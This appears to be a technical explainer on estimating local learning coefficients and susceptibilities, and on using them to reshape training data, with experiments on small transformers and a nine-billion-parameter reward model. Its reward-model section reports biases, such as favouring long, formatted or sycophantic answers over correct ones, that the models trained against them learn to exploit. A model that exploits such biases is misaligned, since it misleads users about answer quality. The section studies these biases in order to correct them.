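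No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum, and the benchmark paper proves that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. The loss w⁴ violates it too. With nβ = 1,000 and a step size of 0.0001, a chain that strays beyond about 3.2 overshoots further at every step and never returns. But typical values of w under the posterior are only around 0.1 from the minimum, so a chain that starts there is very unlikely to get that far. A guarantee for sampling near one solution may therefore be possible even where a global guarantee isn't.

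Estimates that are accurate for linear networks may not be accurate for other networks. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, the LLC can be lower than this, but not higher. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, but its LLC is 1/4 rather than 1/2. The benchmark contains no minima of this shape.

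For nonlinear networks, researchers can mostly check estimates only against bounds, such as those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. An estimate clearly above a valid upper bound must be wrong, but one below it could be right or far too low. Plain SGLD's errors on the most singular linear networks were large underestimates, so an upper bound would not have caught them.

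### Whether reweighting data can raise the LLC

Sampling error isn't the only reason to be careful with claims that certain data "raise the LLC" of a solution. Suppose a solution w₀ gives the best possible answer to every input, so that changing the weights can't reduce the loss on any of them. Near w₀, the excess loss K(w) is then an average of contributions that are all zero or positive. If we multiply each input's contribution by a factor between 1/2 and 2, the new excess loss K′ satisfies

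½·K(w) ≤ K′(w) ≤ 2·K(w).

The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum therefore changes to a value between V(ε/2) and V(2ε). By the power law, these bounds are 2^(−λ) and 2^λ times the original volume, however small ε is. The new volume shrinks at the same rate as the old one as ε decreases, so the LLC stays the same. The same argument works for any other positive bounds on the factors.

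Lau and colleagues, whose definition this argument uses, note that the LLC of a singular model depends on the data distribution. This is compatible with the argument, because the LLC can change when some inputs appear for the first time or disappear, as when the two-weight predictor's LLC rose from 1/2 to 1. It can also change when reweighting alters the best answer to an input. For example, a passage of text can continue in several ways, and giving more weight to one continuation changes the probabilities a language model should assign.

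The estimate can change even when the LLC doesn't. Raising the share of examples that use the second feature from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies each input's probability by a bounded positive factor, so the two-weight predictor's LLC stays at 1. But its estimate at nβ = 1,000 rises from 0.83 to 0.98. At nβ = 1,000,000, the estimates for both shares round to 1.00.

The bracket task comes close to meeting the assumption, because each rule gives the right answer for every training string. Wang and Murfet rely on internal model selection in this task. But if new data only change how often the existing kinds of string appear, neither rule's exact LLC can change. A claim that the data raised or lowered a rule's LLC is then only about the estimate at a particular nβ and γ, and it might not hold at other values.

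Patterning could still work, because multiplying the volume by a constant changes the free energy, even though the large-n formula leaves constants out. For a solution with an LLC of 10, reweighting by factors between 1/2 and 2 can change the free energy by up to 10 × log 2 = 6.9 in either direction. A change of 6.9 would multiply or divide the posterior odds by about 1,000. Reweighting could therefore change which of two solutions the posterior favours without changing either LLC.

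However, the susceptibility of the excess loss can mislead about the direction of that change. Suppose half the training examples have zero loss whatever the value of a single weight w, and the other half have a loss of 2w². The average loss is w². If we multiply the first half's losses by 0.5 and the second half's by 1.5, the average becomes 1.5w². The susceptibility describes how the posterior average of the original excess loss, w², changes under this reweighting. Multiplied by nβ, that average falls from 0.50 to 0.33, which would suggest that the solution has become simpler. But its LLC on the reweighted data is still 1/2, and its free energy has risen by 0.20 because the valley is narrower, so its posterior probability is slightly lower.

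Elliott and Murfet's formula for regular models contains the same effect, in a term that averages to zero over all the data but can be nonzero for individual examples. The draws already collected for the susceptibilities also give a more direct measure. For a small reweighting, the change in a solution's free energy is nβ times the change in its excess loss, averaged over those draws. The reweighting above is not especially small, and this calculation gives 0.25 instead of the exact 0.20, with the right sign.

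### What the consistency theorem proves

An estimated susceptibility differs from the population value both because the researcher has only a sample of the data and because the draws are approximate. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) analyze the error from limited data. They prove that the difference between the susceptibility computed from the training set and the population susceptibility converges to zero in probability as nβ grows without limit and β falls to zero. Under a further condition, the average error over possible training sets also goes to zero.

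A finite sample slightly distorts the loss. By a rough calculation, this distorts the posterior's exponent near the minimum by an amount proportional to √β, so β has to fall as n grows. With β = 1/log n, √β is 0.33 for 10,000 examples, 0.27 for a million and 0.22 for a billion. This setting satisfies the theorem, but the error may shrink very slowly.

The theorem allows singular models, which is its main advance over classical results. It also covers the component observables used for attention heads. But it requires the loss to be a very smooth function of the weights, and the creases in a ReLU network's loss violate this condition. It also assumes exact draws from the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet leave the error from SGLD out of their analysis.

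The theorem has a further limitation for patterning, because it concerns only the absolute error. In a regular model, the susceptibility of the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ)², which is about one millionth for 10,000 examples. The absolute error can therefore approach zero even if the estimate remains twice as large as the true value. The direction of a computed weight change depends on the relative sizes of the matrix entries, so a small absolute error doesn't guarantee that the direction is accurate.

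Researchers can reweight a fixed training set without the theorem, because the covariance formula is exact for the training-set posterior. They need the theorem to draw conclusions about the distribution the data came from, for example when deciding which new examples to generate.

When the observable is for a single component, such as an attention head, the susceptibility in principle includes a factor for how much of the full posterior lies close to the trained values of all the other weights. Researchers don't estimate this factor, so each head's row of the susceptibility matrix is off by an unknown multiple. Dividing each row by its standard deviation removes the multiple and still allows patterns of response to be compared. But equal changes in two standardised rows need not mean equal changes in the two heads, which matters if the target is to strengthen both by the same amount.

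### From an accurate matrix to an unreliable inverse

Even a very accurate estimate of the susceptibility matrix can have a badly wrong pseudo-inverse. Suppose two observables respond to the data in exactly the same way, so that no reweighting can separate them. The coupling σ for separating them is zero, and the pseudo-inverse correctly leaves that direction out. If noise makes the estimated coupling 0.01, the pseudo-inverse multiplies that part of the target by 100. A better estimate of 0.001 makes the computed weight change worse, because the pseudo-inverse then multiplies that part by 1,000.

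Weak but real couplings cause a milder version of the same problem. Elliott and Murfet show that an error of δ in a coupling σ produces an error of roughly δ/σ² in the inverse. The induction circuit's coupling is about 6.5 times weaker than the dominant one, so the same measurement error produces an error about 42 times as large in its inverse. Errors in the inverse also don't average out. If the true coupling is 0.10 and the estimates are equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the average estimate is correct, but the inverses are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3 instead of 10.

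Ridge regularisation limits the effect of estimation error on the multiplier σ/(σ² + r). With r = 0.01, the two estimates give multipliers of 4.0 and 4.6, and the true coupling gives 5.0. The multiplier cannot exceed 1/(2√r), which is 5 here, however small the coupling. Because the ridge formula is continuous, the consistency theorem also applies to it for any fixed r.

But the exact multiplier for a coupling of 0.10 is still 10, so with r = 0.01 the intervention produces only half the intended change, even with unlimited data. This is tolerable if the aim is to push a network in roughly the right direction, but not if a safety argument depends on reaching a particular value. Choosing r well requires knowing how large the measurement errors are, including errors from SGLD, which the theorem doesn't cover.

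The published experiments on small models did not depend much on accurate estimates. For the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet used a single data pattern, so an error in its coupling would change only the strength of the intervention, which they chose separately. For the brackets, they used the difference between two rows. Neither experiment required combining many weakly coupled directions in exact proportions, where noise does the most harm.

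### Whether susceptibilities reflect real structure

Despite these errors, susceptibilities contain information about what a model has learned. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed them for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and grouped tokens in context that drew similar responses from the model's components. They found 510 interpretable clusters. Of these, 50.8 per cent matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity down into simpler parts.

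The match is informative because the two methods use different evidence. Sparse autoencoders use a fixed network's activity, while susceptibilities depend on how the loss changes as the weights vary. Sampling noise alone would be unlikely to produce hundreds of interpretable groups, let alone groups that another method also finds. The unmatched half is harder to judge, since it could include structure that the autoencoders missed and artefacts of the clustering.

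The clusters are weaker evidence of which parts of the network do what. Elliott and Murfet describe a theorem from the same study according to which the clusters come from patterns in the data distribution. Any competent language model has to respond to many of those patterns, however it is organised internally.

Elliott and Murfet report a theoretical result, from work in preparation, that addresses internal organisation more directly. It concerns noisy Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers whose design is known. When such a machine consists of a controller and two subroutines that handle different symbols, the parts of the susceptibility matrix that link each subroutine to the other's symbols are very simple, with rank at most two. If the subroutines are equivalent apart from the names of their symbols and states, the matrix also shows that symmetry.

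## Whether the predicted changes occur in small models

Retraining a network on the altered data tests a prediction made by patterning. Researchers have done this with three small models: a language model with 3 million weights, a classifier of bracket strings, and a model that fills in grids of occupied and empty sites. Each network changed in the intended direction. It is unclear how much of the change is due to the susceptibilities, because in all three cases the researchers departed from the patterning formula somewhere between measuring and retraining.

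### The induction circuit

If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, a model with an induction circuit will predict C next. In a small transformer, the circuit spans two layers of attention heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also records that B came just before. In the second layer, an induction head at the latest B attends to positions that record a preceding B and raises the probability of the token there. This works even for tokens that never appeared together in training.

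*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in models trained by Olsson and colleagues, and that the models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same period. Disabling an induction head in a finished model shows that the model needs it by then, but not that the head's formation produced the ability to use earlier text. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it earlier. Wang and Murfet intervened through the training data instead.

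To do so, they needed to know which data were associated with the circuit, and earlier work had already found a link between the two. Baker and colleagues had sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections and computed the susceptibility of every attention head to every token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a table of numbers varies most. The first component, along which all the heads responded alike, accounted for nearly all the variation and mainly separated the starts of words from their endings.

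The second component explained only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, but it was more informative. It separated word endings from induction patterns, which Baker and colleagues define as repeated pairs of tokens in which the second follows the first less than 5 per cent of the time overall. It also separated five of the 16 heads from the rest. Earlier work using other methods had identified the same five as the induction circuit: two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token. The match held in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts.

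The link depends on comparing heads. Wang and Murfet note that before standardisation, every head's average susceptibility to induction patterns is positive, which Baker and colleagues would normally read as suppression. The circuit stands out only relative to the other heads, so a change along the component is not a change in the circuit alone.

### Reweighting repeated sequences

Wang and Murfet predicted that the circuit would form earlier if induction patterns counted for more in training, and late or never if they counted for less. Following the formula exactly would also have meant changing the weight of word endings in the opposite direction, but they left that weight unchanged. They scored each token on the second component and kept the normal weight of 1 for tokens scoring above zero. They gave tokens scoring below −2, which were the most typical of repeated sequences, a weight of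 0, 1, 2 or 4. The weight changed linearly between −2 and 0, so when the weight below −2 was 4, a token scoring −1 had a weight of 2.5.

The scores track repetition quite precisely. In a medical abstract about an enzyme with a long name, the pieces of the name scored strongly only from its second appearance onwards. The weights scaled the loss on each token and left the text unchanged. A model trained with weight 0 therefore still had repeated sequences in its input, but got no training signal for continuing the strongest-scoring ones.

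Weights of 2 and 4 are not small changes, and they increase the total weight, which the formula keeps fixed. To save computation, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on only enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They repeated that text for about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit normally forms. They trained four models at each weight, including the ordinary weight of 1 as a baseline.

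The experiments used two standard scores to detect the induction circuit. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends, in repeated text, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The previous-token score measures how strongly a head attends one position back.

| Weight on the strongest induction patterns | Induction heads | Variation on the second component (one model each) | Loss on the original text (one model each) |
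|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% | Highest |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% | Lowest |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% | Above baseline |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% | Above baseline, from an earlier step |

The change was in the predicted direction at every weight, and the previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the second component reflects a causal link between those tokens and those heads. The susceptibilities of a finished model could only suggest such a link.

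Setting the weight to 0 changed the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns more than raising it did. At weight 0, they were about ten times smaller than in the baseline models. At weights 2 and 4, they rose sooner but ended only slightly higher, and the second component's share of the variation didn't increase. Extra weight seems to have affected when the circuit formed more than how much it eventually mattered. Wang and Murfet had predicted only the direction of the changes, so these results don't contradict them, but they provide little evidence about whether patterning can reach a chosen value.

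Wang and Murfet also found side effects when they compared one model's susceptibilities for other kinds of token at each weight. At weight 0, the values for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets shifted somewhat. At weights 2 and 4, the final values were mostly close to the baseline.

All the altered models predicted the original text less well than the baseline. This is unsurprising at weight 0, since repetition is common and useful. But the models trained with weights 2 and 4 also had a higher loss, despite forming the circuit sooner. At weights 0 and 2, the loss curves separated from the baseline at about the time the circuit would normally form. At weight 4 they separated sooner, which Wang and Murfet attribute to the circuit's earlier formation and the more extreme weights. Training that emphasises one kind of token makes the model somewhat less accurate on others,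 so strengthening a circuit this way will probably raise the loss on the original text.

One could also have easily guessed the result from the training signal alone. The models might have changed just as much if the researchers had chosen the tokens using the definition of an induction pattern. Wang and Murfet report no such run, so the experiment confirms that the measured pairing is real but does not show that exploiting it requires susceptibilities.

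### Removing one structure and growing another

In two further experiments with the same architecture, Wang and Murfet edited the training text by hand after looking at the map of tokens from the embryology study. They used susceptibilities only afterwards to draw the new maps, not to choose the data.

The first edit targeted the spacing fin, a group of spaces and line breaks that Wang and colleagues had found to be ordered by how many other spaces and line breaks came before them. Wang and Murfet replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces ending in line breaks with a single line break. They expected the fin to disappear. In the retrained model, the tokens that had formed it moved towards one end of the map and spread out, and long runs of spaces no longer joined the rest of the map in an orderly way.

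The second edit was meant to create something new. Wang and Murfet replaced each closing curly bracket, with a 50 per cent chance, with a run of 1 to 50 of them, so each bracket became about 13 on average. The new model's map had a second fin, made of brackets and ordered by how many came before each one, much as the spacing fin is ordered.

The growth of a fin is the more striking result, because damaging a structure is easier than producing one. It is also harder to interpret, because Wang and Murfet mapped the two retrained models on different texts. They used the original text for the first model and the edited text for the second, and the edited text contains long runs of brackets that the original lacks. They show no map of the original model on the edited text, so some of the new fin could come from the unusual input rather than from retraining, though the original model had little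 opportunity to learn to count brackets.

The edits had modest side effects. The susceptibilities to numbers changed noticeably in both models. The model with the bracket fin predicted the original text almost as well as the original model. The model without the spacing fin did slightly worse than the original model on that text, but about as well once the long runs of spaces were removed, so it seems to have become worse only at the skill the edit was meant to suppress.

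These experiments show that susceptibilities reflect a structural change after the data is altered, which any method of patterning requires. The experiments do not test the inverse calculation, which finds the change to the data that would produce a desired structure, because a person chose that change by looking at the map.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

The bracket task is a harder test because the target is a choice between two rules that agree on all the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Half the training strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

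To see which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings of the kind missing from training, which have equal counts in a wrong order. They define out-of-distribution accuracy as the share of these strings that the network rejects, so a network scores 1 if it follows the nesting rule and 0 if it follows the counting rule. The term "accuracy" is slightly misleading, since nothing in the training data makes nesting the correct rule.

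All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in the training data, but their scores on the test strings differed widely. About a quarter scored exactly 0, a tenth scored 0.9 or more, and only three scored exactly 1. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, those with two layers tended towards it, and those with three layers varied greatly. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could shift the score by more than 0.9.

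Nesting was also slower to learn, and networks that learned it often did so long after they had fit the training strings. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, favoured counting in networks with three layers but nesting in networks with two. Which rule is simpler therefore seems to depend on the network, as one would expect if simplicity means a low LLC.

Li and colleagues also found that a structure can reliably accompany a rule and still work against it, which is a warning for anyone choosing observables. On ordinary training strings, some attention heads distinguished the positions at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But when the researchers made every head attend evenly to all earlier positions, networks with one type of head became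 worse at rejecting the test strings, while networks with the other type became better. Strengthening that second type of head to promote nesting might well have backfired.

### Choosing examples by their susceptibility gap

Wang and Murfet avoided this problem by targeting the LLCs of the two whole solutions. To measure how much each example's susceptibility differed between the two rules, they estimated susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks, all with two or three layers. They averaged each string's values over the three highest-scoring networks, which all scored about 0.91, to represent the nesting rule, and over the three lowest-scoring networks, which scored 0.111, 0.001 and 0.000, to represent the counting rule.

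The strings at the two extremes had recognisable shapes, and both rules reject both kinds. The shapes can be described with a running total that, from left to right, adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. In a properly nested string, this total never drops below zero and ends at zero. The strings predicted to be hardest for nesting, which Wang and Murfet called "almost nested", were valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". At the other extreme were the "almost equal" strings, such as "))(())", in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and the running total spends more steps below zero than above it.

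The formula requires a separate weight for every example. Wang and Murfet instead described each kind of string with a few simple conditions and generated thousands of new strings that met them. This required some judgement. At the "almost equal" extreme, some properly nested strings had gaps about as large, but the researchers saw no clear pattern in them and left them out.

They then built two new training sets from the original 200,000 strings. For the first, they removed 36,600 of the strings that a network should reject and added two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. About 0.5 per cent of random strings are almost nested, so the share of almost-nested strings among those to be rejected rose from roughly that figure to over a third. The share of almost-equal strings rose from roughly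 4 per cent to about 70 per cent. Both changes are very large, although the method was derived from small changes.

Wang and Murfet first estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each training set. Then they trained 100 new networks on each set, one for each combination of ten random starts and ten orderings of the data.

| Training set | Predicted change in LLC | Estimated change in LLC | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy after retraining |
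|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rises for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Rises for counting | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first result is clear. The LLCs moved as predicted, and all 100 networks trained with the added strings learned counting, whereas a sizeable minority of those trained on the original data had learned nesting. Both rules handle every added string correctly, so the change in behaviour did not come from training on the test cases.

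The second shift was smaller. Networks that follow the nesting rule imperfectly score below 1, so the mean score doesn't equal the share of networks that learned nesting. If every network scored either 0 or 0.9, about 34 per cent would have learned nesting on the original data and 55 per cent on the new set. The difference between the means would then be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to almost-equal strings being fairly common already. Networks may also have been easier to push towards counting, because most of them learned it anyway and they learn it sooner.

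### When the LLCs move the wrong way

Wang and Murfet chose the almost-equal strings to make counting more complex. The strings produced the intended behaviour, but they lowered the complexity of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting than for counting.

The explanation based on internal model selection has two parts. Susceptibilities should predict how new data will change each LLC, and training should then favour whichever rule has gained an advantage in LLC. The first part held on one training set and failed on the other. The second part held on both, since behaviour followed the difference between the LLCs each time, but random guessing would get both cases right a quarter of the time.

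Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation broke down because the change in the data was too large. This is plausible, since one kind of string grew to 70 per cent of those to be rejected. If so, the measured slopes did not reliably predict the effects of interventions of the size used.

Another possible explanation is that the selection rule used only the gap, which is the difference between two susceptibilities. A string with a susceptibility of 2 for counting and 0 for nesting has a gap of 2, and so does a string with −1 and −3. Adding strings of the second kind should lower both LLCs, and lower nesting's more, which is what happened. The linear prediction might then have been right, and the error would lie in assuming that a large gap meant a rise in counting's LLC. Wang and Murfet describe the almost-equal strings as having high susceptibility in counting networks, which is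 evidence against this explanation, but they selected the strings by the difference alone. Measuring the average susceptibility of the generated strings at each solution would help to test the explanation.

The LLC estimates may also be part of the problem. Reweighting can't change the exact LLC of a rule that fits every string perfectly, so the reported rises and falls may be changes only in the estimates. This argument applies imperfectly because the networks only approximate their rules, but it is a reason not to read too much into whether a single LLC estimate rose or fell.

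Finally, the new strings could have influenced training for reasons unrelated to the LLC. A network that has only partly learned to check nesting will probably make mistakes on strings that are valid until the last two brackets, while a network that counts can reject them because the totals differ. Adding many such strings would then penalise the nesting rule for its errors early in training, even though the finished rule makes none. Tracking the loss on the added strings during training could test this. Adding the same number of strings with no gap would also help, by showing whether the mix of rules shifts anyway.

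An incorrect explanation may not matter much to a developer who can retrain 100 small networks and test whether the intervention worked. It matters far more when nobody can construct the test strings, because the developer would then have to rely on the predicted LLCs, and one of the two predictions in this experiment was wrong.

### Percolation and colliding particles

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, later tested susceptibilities on data from simulated physical systems, where the data distribution has adjustable parameters with a clear meaning. They began with percolation, the study of when randomly placed sites join up into a path. Each site in a 16×16 grid was occupied with probability h, and they kept only grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites ran from the bottom row to the top. They trained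 a transformer with about 15 million weights on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6 to predict the sites one by one, starting at the bottom.

The perturbation here is a small change in h. If K is the number of occupied sites in a grid x, the susceptibility of an observable φ is approximately

χ(h) = −(1/(h(1 − h))) × Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(K, loss on x)).

The inner covariance, over grids, measures whether the model at given weights does worse on fuller grids. The outer covariance, over posterior samples of the weights, measures whether this tendency is stronger when φ is high. The observable was the loss on grids with the same h.

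This overall susceptibility was not very useful. It was negative below the middle of the range, positive above it, and faded as training went on. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the model fitting the middle of the range first and the ends later, which has little to do with percolation. Most sites in a grid don't affect whether a path exists, and these sites dominated the loss.

So Hitchcock and colleagues isolated the part of the susceptibility that came from the loss at critical sites. A site is critical if, given everything already revealed, it must be occupied for the grid to percolate. For example, if the bottom row has only one occupied site, the site directly above it is critical, because no path could otherwise leave the row. The contribution from critical sites was positive at every value of h and largest when h was small. The researchers concluded that sparser grids should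 make percolation easier to learn.

They tested this by retraining the model on data mixtures weighted towards low or high h. To score each model, they gave it the first eight rows of a grid, had it generate the other eight, and measured the height of the tallest cluster, which is 16 if the grid percolates. They used the same evenly mixed test grids for every model. Models trained mostly on sparse grids learned to produce tall clusters sooner, and those trained mostly on dense grids learned later, as predicted.

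This is a clearer success than the bracket experiment because the researchers changed the same quantity that the susceptibility described. The task was also simpler than patterning, since it involved adjusting one parameter and didn't require inverting a matrix. A short calculation is consistent with the result. A model that ignores percolation assigns probability h to a critical site being occupied, so its loss there is 1.05 at h = 0.35 and 0.51 at h = 0.6. Learning the rule therefore reduces the loss per critical site about twice as much in the sparsest grids as in the densest.

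Hitchcock and colleagues compared the susceptibility with three measures that take less compute. The ordinary loss did not rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the values of h. The third measure, the dot product between the gradient of the overall loss and the gradient of the loss at critical sites, ranked them consistently. But it changed sign twice while the model was learning to percolate, and it separated the values of h less clearly than the susceptibility did.

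The second system was a box of 64 particles that fall, collide and bounce. A transformer with about 433,000 weights learned to predict where they would be a moment later. This data had no natural parameter to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one. They chose ψ, the total force of all collisions in a state, and multiplied the probability of each state by exp(hψ). Raising h from zero favours states with more or harder collisions. The same construction works for many other quantities, and adding more of them takes little extra computation because they can all use the same posterior samples.

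In this model only the attention heads carry information between particles, so the researchers measured the loss while varying only the heads' weights. Early in training, the susceptibility of this loss to collisions was positive, meaning that more collisions would raise the expected loss. Later it quickly turned negative as the model's errors on colliding particles fell steeply. The susceptibility measured with all weights varying stayed flat during this change.

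The sign change supports using susceptibilities to monitor training more than to steer it. It appeared at the same time as the new ability, not before it, and the same transition was directly visible in the errors on colliding particles. The researchers also found it only because they knew which component and which physical quantity to examine. They chose the sampler settings by checking that the sampled losses were stable, and did not study how much other settings would change the susceptibilities. They also did not retrain the model with more or fewer collisions, so nobody yet knows whether they could have used the sign of the susceptibility to decide which states to add.

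## A test on a nine-billion-parameter reward model

In the small-model experiments, researchers always replaced part of the patterning formula with something simpler before retraining. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test that uses the formula much more directly, computing a separate weight for each training example. They chose a fault that developers would like to fix, which is that reward models, which score other models' answers, tend to give high scores to long and heavily formatted answers whether or not they are right.

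### Reward models and their biases

A developer who wants to train a language model on human preferences can't ask a person to judge every answer the model produces. Instead, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This training also pushes the language model towards bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

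The reward model's loss depends on how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. If this gap is g, the model's probability for the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The loss is 0.69 with no gap and 2.13 with a gap of −2.

Part of the bias towards length is already in the data. Across open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Adding a clause to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. These scores imply a probability of only 46 per cent that the correct answer is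 better than the longer wrong one.

Such biases persist in newer models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that a leading open reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

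### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, RM-Bench, to measure how far style misleads a reward model. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most cases, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising a stronger model's writing. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and lists.

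Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the three Normal ones, the styles match, and in the three Hard ones, the incorrect answer is more elaborate. In the chat section, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the formatted incorrect ones average 489.

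Random guessing scores 50 per cent on every split, so a score below that on Hard means that style usually outweighs correctness. When Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, the most accurate overall scored 89.0 per cent on Easy and 46.6 per cent on Hard. Some newer models, trained on far larger curated datasets, do much better on Hard.

### One weight for every preference pair

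Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public set of preference pairs. The model had the usual fault of being much less accurate on Hard (42.4 per cent) than on Easy (87.6 per cent).

They then estimated susceptibilities around this model, using four chains of 100 draws. The observables were the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard, so the matrix had three rows and one column per pair. They noticed that 2,504 pairs had exactly the same three susceptibilities. Their software had cut these pairs off before the end of the prompt, which made the chosen and rejected answers identical. They dropped these pairs, leaving 74,508.

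The patterning target was (2, −1, −2), which meant raising the loss on Easy, lowering it a little on Normal and lowering it more on Hard. Part of the high Easy score comes from the bias, so a model that ignored style would do worse on Easy. Wang and colleagues chose this target and a strength α of 250 after trying a range of each.

The pseudo-inverse turned the target into one weight per pair. A pair gained weight if training on it tended to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. Many pairs from OffsetBias, the part of the dataset that other researchers built to counter style bias, had this effect. In one, the prompt asks for a way to reduce water pollution, the chosen answer is a single sentence about disposing of hazardous materials, and the rejected answer is a long formatted list about air pollution.

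The weights had an average of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. In theory the average should be exactly 1, but the loss estimates came from small batches, so Wang and colleagues divided by the total weight during retraining. About 3,900 of the weights, or 5.3 per cent, were negative, which was a bigger complication.

### Swapping labels in place of negative weights

A negative weight makes training increase the loss on a pair. Applying it directly is risky because the loss has no upper limit, and the more the model favours the rejected answer, the harder the negative weight pushes it in that direction. Wang and colleagues instead swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value, so a weight of −0.5 became 0.5 on the reversed pair.

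Both versions push the score gap g downwards, but with different force. At a gap of 2, the literal version pushes with a force of 0.12 per unit of weight and the swapped version with 0.88. The forces are equal at a gap of 0 and reversed at a gap of −2. The swapped version's force is e^g times the literal version's, so it acts strongly on pairs whose original label the model has learned well and fades once the model's scores agree with the reversed label.

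This keeps training stable, but it differs from the change the formula prescribes, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a heuristic. Because of it, the retrained model also learned, for thousands of pairs, to prefer the answer the dataset marks as worse.

### Results with the three-part target

They retrained from Gemma 2 9B Instruct on the weighted pairs, with five random seeds, and compared the results with five runs on the original data. They also tested every model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and answers that were not used to compute the susceptibilities.

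| | Original data | Three-part target | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 (1.4) |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 (0.4) |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 (1.2) |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 (0.4) |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 (0.4) |

The gain on Hard is almost 12 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. It is also close to the largest gain reported for SteerRM, a method that needs no retraining. The results were as intended on Easy and Hard. On Normal, the target was a lower loss, but accuracy fell slightly.

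### Removing a bias or trading one split for another

The score on Easy fell by almost exactly as much as the score on Hard rose. A model that stopped relying on style would show the same pattern, so the matching loss and gain don't rule out a benefit. If such a model still judged content as well as before, it would score about 70.6 per cent on all three splits, which would be a 17-point drop on Easy.

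If content adds a fixed amount to the log odds of picking the correct answer, and style adds some amount on Easy and subtracts the same amount on Hard, then the contribution of style is half the difference between the log odds on Easy and Hard. By this rough estimate, it fell by two-thirds, from 1.13 before patterning to 0.38 afterwards. The log odds on Normal, where style is matched, fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. On average, then, the retrained models relied much less on style and were only slightly worse at judging content.

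The average combines very different results across subjects, though. RM-Bench divides its safety prompts into harmful ones, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

| Subject | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
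| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful prompts | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless but alarming prompts | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

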